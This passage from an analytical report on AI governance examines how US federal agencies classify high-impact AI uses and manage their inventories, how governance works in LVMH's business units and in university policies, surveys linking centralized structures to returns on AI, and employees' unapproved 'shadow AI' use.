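NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use that had not met every requirement. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, and Health and Human Services had neither posted an update nor replied.

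The Department of Agriculture (USDA) also missed the deadline, according to its inspector general's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The department had completed the tasks that one central office can do alone, naming a chief AI officer on time and publishing a strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory. But it had missed most of those that change how the department works. It had not updated its policies, written one for generative AI or put the minimum practices in place.

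The inspector general's staff picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, and found that the chief information officer's office had not performed or documented the required reviews. Of the department's 82 operating AI uses, 73 had started without a security authorization. The staff also could not confirm that the list of 82 was complete, because the department compiled it by asking AI system owners to report their systems once a year.

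USDA agreed to fix these problems. One remedy is a checklist for every technology purchase, on which someone must confirm that any AI is in the inventory and has an impact rating. This should catch more AI than a yearly questionnaire, though it would miss a model that somebody downloads for free.

### Similar uses, different labels

Some of the disagreement about "principal basis" occurs inside a single department. Brookings found that, within the Department of Homeland Security, ICE exempted uses whose output was not the principal basis for a decision. CBP labeled such uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. The Department of Justice appears to have listed the same tool twice, with one office calling it high-impact and another not. The tool, PATTERN, predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has helped determine who is eligible for early release.

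These differences resemble those between the ethics boards that reviewed the same study. The bureaus applied the same text, and PATTERN has the same purpose whichever office fills in the form. A central AI officer could find such conflicts by sorting the inventory by product name.

General-purpose chat tools are harder to classify. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* examined VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which VA let staff use for work that could involve patient information. VA had not rated either tool high-impact, and its leaders compared them to search engines. But it had given Ambient AI Scribe, a tool made for clinical notes, a high-impact rating, which required testing and human oversight.

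Doctors can also use a chat tool to draft clinical notes, and if a note omits an allergy, the patient faces much the same risk whichever tool wrote it. VA had reviewed the specialized scribe based on its use, but the general chat tools had no single use to review. The inspector general also found no dedicated way to report safety problems in AI-written notes. VA agreed to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and agreed "in principle" to define which clinical uses it would allow.

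In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tried to settle what "principal basis" means in federal hiring, which it oversees. Its memorandum, described in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), advises agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision.

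This is convincing for applicants whose files the official reads, but much less so for the rest. Suppose a federal office used the university's ranking tool on 300 applications, and its recruiters read only the top 20. They would have independently reviewed those 20 applicants but rejected the other 280 solely because of the ranking. An office that followed OPM's general conclusion but ignored its condition could exempt the tool from testing for age bias.

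Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but called the advice on evaluating applicants the "most striking example" of the problem. OPM may be right that some agencies had been too cautious, and it reminded them that a high-impact label does not forbid a use. But that is also a reason to label résumé screening high-impact and do the tests.

### Visible, or classified away?

Defenders of the federal rules can point out that much of this criticism depends on the inventories. People outside the government could compare ICE's labels with CBP's only because the bureaus had to publish them. The inventories have also improved since fiscal year 2022, when, according to GAO, 15 of 20 agencies' inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data.

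Labels also appear to have been fairly stable. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those with the old higher-risk label, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Another eight became high-impact without having had the old label. DHS (2024) rated 39 of 158 active uses (25%) as affecting safety or rights, and in January 2026 the department rated 51 of 205 (also 25%) as high-impact.

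Critics reply that agencies lowered the ratings that mattered most. Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were in law enforcement at the Department of Justice, including a tool for sorting threats at FBI field offices. More than half of the downgrades relied on the "principal basis" test. DHS exempted 46 uses on OMB's list, nearly as many as it labeled high-impact. One was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps ICE find people to arrest, which DHS argued only supplies addresses.

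The 110 exemptions are enough to affect the totals. If all of them were really high-impact, the 2025 share without NASA would be about 17%, roughly the same as in 2024. Some of the exemptions are surely correct, though. OMB's new wording made exemptions easier to defend, but agencies were already making them under the old rules. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that DHS lowered its ratings of several immigration tools in 2024, before OMB adopted the new wording.

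Rating changes made close to or after the deadline look more suspicious. The Department of Energy had set up a working group on high-impact AI, according to FedScoop, and then removed the high-impact label from the only two deployed uses that had it. Both were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so the new rating may well be right if staff used them for ordinary office work.

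DHS's July changes are harder to explain. CBP downgraded a tool for checking travelers' identities without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had listed. ICE moved a license plate reader back to "pilot", although the reader had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries too. The department also retired a tool that had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond, and one that screened résumés for ICE. DHS gave no reason for these retirements. The minimum practices may have prompted them, or the tools may not have worked.

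Even accurate labels don't guarantee safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure includes practices still in progress, and VA's April update would lower it considerably. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GAO found the required information in DHS's January inventory. Both findings can be true because an entry marked "in-progress" fills the required field before the safeguard is in place.

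In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had omitted from its AI inventory several tools that contractors provided to help build criminal cases.

On balance, the rules have made federal AI use much more visible but only slightly easier to compare. Some agencies list the same product several times, and others omit the identification numbers needed to follow a use from year to year. The evidence that agencies avoided the safeguards by how they classified their AI tools is strong for some DHS tools but weak for the government as a whole.

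Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggests asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is an easier test than "principal basis". Bureaus would probably agree more often on the answer. But the test would also cover an AI assistant that summarizes a file for an official, so agencies would have to write many more impact assessments when they have struggled to finish the ones they are already required to write.

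OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum issued that December, added to the minimum rules. It required agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. New contracts for language models must address the "Unbiased AI Principles", and staff need a way to report outputs that violate them. Unlike M-25-21, the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. OMB has been slower to fill some older gaps. GAO (2026) found that OMB's government-wide guidance did not fully address the privacy problems that experts had identified.

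### One officer, two jobs

OMB wants the chief AI officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals as well as oversee compliance. Adoption is easier to count than compliance, as with the university's target of fifty AI uses. In April 2026, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, announced that more than three-quarters of the larger agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

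USDA's inspector general blamed the department's failures on a process that put AI implementation ahead of security and governance. According to FedScoop's account of the VA inspector general's review, VA provided its chat tools without proper safeguards while following the administration's push to reduce oversight. Neither case shows that a separate compliance officer would have done better, since the pressure to adopt AI came from the White House and that officer would have faced it too.

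There is also evidence that agencies are too cautious about adopting AI. Nearly 60% of the uses for which agencies reported a stage were still pilots or not yet deployed, and technologists who spoke to Brookings described a risk-averse culture. That supports making one officer responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks, but writing these duties into the rules doesn't ensure that anyone carries out either. GAO found that several bodies at the IRS oversaw individual AI uses, but none managed AI investments across the agency.

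M-25-21 provides some protection against a biased officer. The independent reviewer must not have worked on developing the AI, and privacy and civil rights officials sit on the governance board of each larger agency. But the reviewer works for the same agency and can only comment, so the official who accepts the risk can sign despite the reviewer's objections. And once an agency rules that a listed use is not high-impact, M-25-21 no longer requires an independent review. OMB could close that gap by requiring a privacy or civil rights official to countersign each such exemption. If each took four hours, the 110 exemptions in the 2025 inventory would require only 440 hours of work across the government.

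## AI governance in companies and universities

Companies and universities publish much less about their own AI use than US federal agencies do. Outsiders learn how they govern it mostly from case studies, published policies and surveys, and many of the surveys come from firms that sell AI, security software or advice.

### One charter, more than fifty business units

One of the more detailed case studies is *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). It describes a multinational group with more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. The paper does not name the group, but five of the nine authors work at LVMH, the French luxury company, and the other four work at Stanford.

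Each unit runs its own data systems and decides which AI to build and use. Headquarters issued a charter of principles, such as explainability, fairness and privacy. It formally applied to every unit, and each unit had to work out for itself how to comply. In 2024, headquarters was still developing a way to check compliance.

Between June 2024 and May 2025, the researchers worked in batches to assess the group's AI systems, including ones that recommend products, forecast sales and choose advertising audiences. They sent staff written questions, interviewed them and compared the answers with internal documents. The questions covered nine topics, from reliability to accountability.

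Units adopted the charter very unevenly. Its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether a unit had someone to champion it. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others looked only at performance. Staff had tools for testing fairness, including some the group had built, but often did not know which measures mattered for a particular use.

High-risk projects often had no single escalation path, so an employee with doubts about a project might not have known who could resolve them. Units could also handle an incident themselves without telling the rest of the group. Raytheon had a similar problem with export controls when it fixed a fault in one unit without checking the others.

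The study is good evidence that a charter without enforcement leads to uneven practice, at least in a group this loosely organized. It is weaker evidence that enforcement would have solved the problem, because the researchers had no enforced charter for comparison. The ethics boards that reviewed the veterans' study were all applying a binding federal regulation, and they still disagreed. Enforcement might have made every LVMH unit address fairness, but in different ways.

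The researchers also relied on interviews and documents and had no access to the systems' code or data. LVMH's staff chose which systems to assess, and the study covered only AI the group had developed itself. Employees writing about their own company have a reason to be tactful, though these findings are not especially flattering.

### The three-layer proposal

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose an arrangement with three layers, which they call the Adaptive Responsible AI Governance (ARGO) framework.

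| Layer | What it contains | How the university could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared foundation | A charter, standard documents, legal guidance, defined responsibilities and a checklist for finding high-risk uses | Every use needs a register entry, and ranking job applicants always counts as high-risk |
| Central advice and tools | Testing software, training, and a way for units to report that a central tool doesn't suit them | The center supplies a ready-made test for age bias |
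| Local implementation | Units apply the tools, monitor their AI, review their own uses and report incidents | The personnel office runs the test and reports the result |

This is a version of the approach in which the center sets minimum requirements and departments decide the rest. Its most useful addition is the middle layer, which gives departments expert help without giving the experts power over them. The study offers some support for this layer, since teams seemed more likely to use tools already built into the platforms they worked on. Headquarters had also helped develop more than half of the units' AI systems, so it could have built some safeguards into them directly.

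The proposal calls for clear roles and an escalation process but leaves each organization to decide who may reject or stop a high-risk use. It also advises organizations to "prioritize visibility over control". That advice suits a sales forecast, because a bad forecast mostly hurts the unit that uses it. But if the personnel office's ranking tool led it to reject older applicants unfairly, a university with visibility alone could see the problem but not stop it.

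The researchers did not test the framework. A fair trial would introduce it in some units a year before the rest and compare how many planted faults each group's reviewers found.

### What 130 universities wrote down

Universities have also tended to write central principles with little force. In *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, Manikonda and Outlaw (2026) used software to collect and analyze AI policies from 130 American research universities in 34 states. Only eight of the universities' business schools had their own policy, including Harvard Business School, Wharton and MIT Sloan.

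The university-wide texts emphasized data security and procurement most, while the business schools' texts concentrated on teaching and on particular tools. This is roughly the division of labor that follows from Hayek's argument. A vendor's handling of data affects the whole university, but a finance professor knows best whether students should learn to value a bond without AI. The difference may also arise because procurement offices and teachers each write about their own work.

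Eight is a very small number of schools, and all eight are prestigious. Most business schools probably either lack the time or expertise to write an AI policy or leave the question to each instructor. A university that delegates judgment to its departments should therefore not assume those departments will write rules.

Manikonda and Outlaw also report that 95% of the university policies used more permissive words, such as "may" and "can", than binding words, such as "must" and "prohibited". They scored each policy by subtracting the number of permissive words from the number of binding words. The average score was about −8, and the lowest was −63.

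This is a crude measure. A long policy with ten uses of "must" and thirty of "may" scores −20, while a vague paragraph with two uses of "may" and no requirements scores −2. A simple count would also treat "Staff may not upload patient records" as permissive because it contains "may". "Should" was counted as a strong word, although Britain's Ministry of Defence uses it for advice that staff can decline to follow. The 95% is therefore a poor estimate of how many universities have binding rules. Several universities called their texts "guidelines", which is better evidence of reluctance because it leaves unclear whether anybody has to follow them.

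The two researchers also compared each business school's policy with its university's, using software that scores how similar two texts are. The average score was 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only the business schools at Berkeley and Northwestern had policies that closely matched their university's. These scores do not establish whether the policies conflict. A school with a low score may only have added rules about coursework, and two texts that differ only in the word "not" could score as nearly identical and still contradict each other.

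Many of these policies deal with students' coursework, so they are only partly about internal AI use. Manikonda and Outlaw recommend university-wide rules on matters such as sensitive data, with departments adding their own, but they did not measure outcomes either, so their data do not show whether universities that do this have fewer leaks.

### Do central structures earn more?

People who favor central control often cite surveys in which centralized companies earn more from AI. One widely repeated figure comes from the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025). Chief AI officers who led a centralized or hub-and-spoke arrangement reported a 36% higher return on AI investment than those with a decentralized one. In its press release, IBM (2025) wrote that organizations with such arrangements "can realize" the higher return, which suggests much more strongly that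 the arrangement causes it.

The 36% figure does not show that full centralization works better than a mixed, hub-and-spoke arrangement, because IBM combined the two. Departments in a hub-and-spoke company may make most of the decisions. IBM also surveyed only chief AI officers or people in equivalent posts, 624 in all, so the comparison left out organizations without such an officer. These respondents have an interest in finding that AI leadership is valuable, as do the sponsors. IBM sells AI and consulting, and its partner, the Dubai Future Foundation, helps oversee the appointment of chief AI officers across Dubai's government.

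In the same survey, 68% of the officers said they start AI projects even if they can't measure the effects, so some of the reported returns may be based on impressions rather than measurements.

Success with AI may lead to centralization, rather than the other way around. Companies that do well with AI are likely to expand its use, and IBM observes that organizations generally move from decentralized to centralized or hub-and-spoke arrangements as they do so.

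Suppose 100 companies start out decentralized. For reasons unrelated to structure, 30 of them earn a 30% return on AI and 70 earn 10%. Then 20 of the more successful companies and 10 of the others create a central office, and their returns stay the same. A survey would now find an average return of 23% at the centralized companies, about 80% higher than the 13% at the rest, even though centralizing had no effect.

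Results from a later IBM survey hint that the strongest companies may have appointed chief AI officers first. If so, the gap in returns between companies with and without such an officer should shrink as ordinary companies follow. In 2025, companies with a chief AI officer reported a 10% higher return than those without one. According to IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer*, the advantage in 2026 was 5%, while the share of surveyed organizations with such an officer had risen from 26% to 76%. But the two surveys drew on different samples, which could explain both changes.

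*The Nordic AI Inflection Point* (Sack, Wenström and colleagues, 2026), a BCG report, found that decentralized Nordic companies get roughly half the return on AI. This finding, which codemeetscreed cited, concerns the structure of the whole company, not who governs its AI. A company can let its subsidiaries set their own prices and still have one office approve all AI, or do the reverse.

Many of the largest Nordic companies are also the most decentralized. Large companies may find it harder to earn a high return on AI for reasons other than decentralization, such as older computer systems or operations in dozens of countries. When BCG asked what most held AI back, the executives cited a lack of staff time and resources more often than organizational structure.

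BCG asked a more relevant question, about who runs the company's AI agenda, and published the answers by country. In the Danish edition of *The Nordic AI Inflection Point*, Wenström, Grönlund and colleagues report higher returns where the center led or shared the lead. But they had only 75 Danish respondents, who estimated their own companies' returns in broad bands, one of which ran from about one to four times the investment. Only 5% of the Danish companies, or about four, reported returns of at least five times the investment. One group in the chart splits into 33%, 33% and 33%, so it may include as few as three companies.

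Sack and colleagues at BCG recommend central budgets and executive oversight, but they want the managers responsible for a business unit's profits to answer for its AI results.

Athens CEO's *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap* (2026) reports that organizations that build controls into their AI systems deploy 16 times as many AI agents as those that govern manually. Built-in controls may well make expansion easier, but having many agents is also a reason to automate controls, because a company with thousands of agents can hardly check each one by hand.

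A survey of returns would not measure safety, even if it measured returns perfectly. In most years the personnel office's ranking tool would appear in such a survey as a success, although the university would be better off without it. Ensuring compliance with ethics and governance rules was also among the lower priorities of the chief AI officers IBM surveyed in 2025. These surveys are weak evidence for coordinating investment centrally and almost no evidence that central review prevents harm.

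### Does strict approval drive AI use out of sight?

Critics of central approval argue that staff who face a slow or strict process will use AI without telling anyone. If they are right, tighter review could make an organization less safe. Suppose a strict process leads staff to hide 40% of their dangerous uses of AI, and the reviewer catches 80% of the rest, which is 48% of the total. If a lighter process leads staff to hide 10%, a reviewer who catches only 60% of the rest still catches 54% of the total.

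Shadow AI is common. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, described in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. A Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at large organizations found that up to a third used AI without the IT department's oversight, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month, and *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers secretly use banned ones. The figures differ partly because they variously cover banned tools, unapproved tools and tools that the IT department doesn't monitor.

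It is harder to establish why employees use AI without approval, but a lack of approved tools seems to be part of the reason. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 British and American employees, and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if there was no approved option, according to TechIntelPro. In an MIT study described by Fortune (2025), only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI chatbots, but employees at more than 90% regularly used personal ones. At least half of the companies therefore had employees using AI without any official subscription, and these employees may have had no approval process to avoid.

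Poor tools probably contribute too. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that company-approved tools commonly fail to meet employees' needs. The consultancy KPMG also argues that workers turn to outside tools to get around slow or outdated company systems, though it sells advice on this problem. Hale reports that shadow AI persists even as companies supply more AI, which suggests that having some approved tool is not enough to stop it.

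But surveys have found more shadow AI use among senior staff than among other employees, which casts doubt on the theory that slow approval is the main cause. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports a survey by the software firm TrustedTech in which 65% of decision-makers used shadow AI, compared with 31% of employees below them. The Journal of Accountancy cites another survey in which 93% of executives and senior managers used it, compared with 59% of all respondents. Executives should find it easier than anyone to get a tool approved or a rule changed. They may be too busy to ask, or they may think the rules don't apply to them.

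People also hide their AI use for reasons other than the rules. In the study of 48,000 people, 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI, while 44% admitted breaking a policy. If both shares refer to the same group, at least 17% hid their use without admitting any breach. Some may have worried that a manager would think less of their work.

Strict rules can also be a response to unapproved use. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after it found that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. A researcher who surveyed the company a year later might have found both strict rules and a history of unapproved use, and wrongly concluded that the rules came first.

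These causes call for different remedies, so the university should find out which one it faces.

| Why staff avoid approval | What the university would probably see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The queue is slow | Unapproved use rises when waiting times rise | Quick approval for low-risk uses |
| No approved tool does the job | Unapproved use falls after a good tool arrives | Supply a better tool |
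| Staff fear their managers' opinion | People hide even permitted uses | Managers discuss their own use openly |
| Senior people ignore the rules | Unapproved use is highest among executives | Apply the same monitoring to executives |

There is fairly good evidence that missing or inadequate tools lead some people to use AI without their organization's knowledge. The evidence that slow approval has the same effect is more indirect and relies a good deal on what people say they would find acceptable. The university could test whether slow approval has this effect by promising a decision within five days to 20 of its 40 departments, chosen at random, and comparing traffic to public AI sites on its network before and after. The test would miss staff who use their own phones, so it should also include an anonymous survey.

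Poor governance of AI use may be expensive. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 IBM study in which one in five organizations had suffered a data breach because of shadow AI. Organizations with a lot of shadow AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach, but they may also have had weaker security in general, so shadow AI may not have caused the whole difference.

### AI that arrives without an application

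Shadow AI also weakens the comparison with research ethics, because researchers usually have to apply for ethics review, while AI can enter an organization without any application. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, warns that AI features embedded in business platforms make AI use harder to see and audit.

An organization can gain new AI features without buying a new product. For example, a university's video-meeting software might add automatic summaries in an overnight update, then summarize a confidential disciplinary hearing the next morning. The IBM Institute for Business Value reports that each vendor has offered a typical executive more than 30 uses for generative AI. At that rate, 20 vendors would offer more than 600 uses, many of them in software the organization already has.

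The export-control cases suggested that somebody should make the right decision before the first upload. That advice is still sound, but a vendor may turn on a feature before anyone at the university knows it exists, and grant proposals and purchase checklists would not reveal it. This weakens the case for relying on an approval step, whether central or departmental.

It strengthens the case for central control of contracts and software settings. The university could protect all forty departments with a single contract term requiring vendors to leave new AI features off until its IT office turns them on.

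### Approvals that go out of date

AI products change much faster than research protocols, which normally stay the same until the researchers ask to change them, or circuit boards, whose classification can remain correct for years. In 2025, IBM found that a typical organization used 11 generative AI models and planned to use at least 16 by the end of 2026.

If a vendor replaces its model every four months, a review that takes 286 days, the median in the veterans' study, would end after the vendor had replaced the model twice, so the reviewer would be approving a version the vendor no longer offers. Even the cancer board's improved time of 45 days would leave only about eleven weeks to use the approved model before the next replacement.

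For AI, later reviews may matter more than the first one, which makes the dental network's central board more relevant than it first seemed, since it helped mainly with amendments and continuing reviews. StrokeNet's decision to let hospitals approve routine staff changes also looks wise, because approving every small update would leave a central AI office little time for other work.

Rapid change also makes monitoring more valuable relative to approval, which favors departments. A clinic can notice within days that a new version of the summarizing tool leaves out allergies. The center can help by giving every clinic the same fifty test charts to run after each update, so their results are comparable.

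### Thousands of small uses

An ethics board may handle a few hundred studies a year. According to codemeetscreed, employees at the Spanish bank BBVA built more than 20,000 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Reviewing them all at two hours each would take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for about 22 people. BBVA avoided most of this work by controlling the platform centrally and letting employees build on it.

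Central ethics boards are a weaker model for AI governance because AI has so many uses. Many hospitals could rely on one review because they were running the same trial, but a chatbot that drafts rejection letters has little in common with one that checks travel claims. A central office can therefore review a shared product once, but it still has no easy way to review every use.

By contrast, the lesson from Indiana University's fruit flies, that marking a catalogue once can replace inspecting every package, applies even more strongly to AI. If BBVA's platform blocks customers' account numbers, the block covers all 20,000 GPTs without separate work on each one. If 200 of those GPTs were dangerous, a random check of 400 would find only about four of them. Triage and built-in limits are useful in ethics review, but an organization of this size could hardly manage AI without them.

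### When nobody has defined a violation

The US government could count 750 violations at RTX because export law defines what a violation is. Some uses of AI also break clear laws, such as when a hospital sends patient records to a vendor that has no right to hold them. But often no law settles whether an AI summary is too careless or a ranking is fair enough. Some staff at LVMH, for example, did not know which measures of fairness applied to their work.

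Ethics boards disagreed about a shared federal regulation, and US agencies disagreed about a shared memorandum. Departments that have only an undefined principle such as "use AI fairly" will probably disagree at least as much.

The lessons about detecting errors apply less well to the ranking tool. An auditor at RTX could compare an engineer's classification with the correct one, but an auditor of the ranking tool may have no agreed answer to compare its output with. The university therefore first has to write its own definition of an error. It could decide, for example, that a discharge summary fails if it omits an allergy or a current drug. Clinicians should write most of that definition, and the central office should make sure that one exists.

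Vague law could speed or slow the growth of central offices. An AI office that enforces the university's own rules has less reason than an ethics office to fear federal penalties. But if it cannot predict what a court will call negligent, it may choose the most cautious reading of the law, as ethics offices did.

A university can test many AI tools on large numbers of invented cases before using them, whereas an ethics board cannot run a trial a thousand times in advance to see who would be harmed. For example, the university could give a tool that ranks applicants 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and count how often the older applicant ranks lower. Two days of such testing might settle an argument that could otherwise occupy a committee for months.
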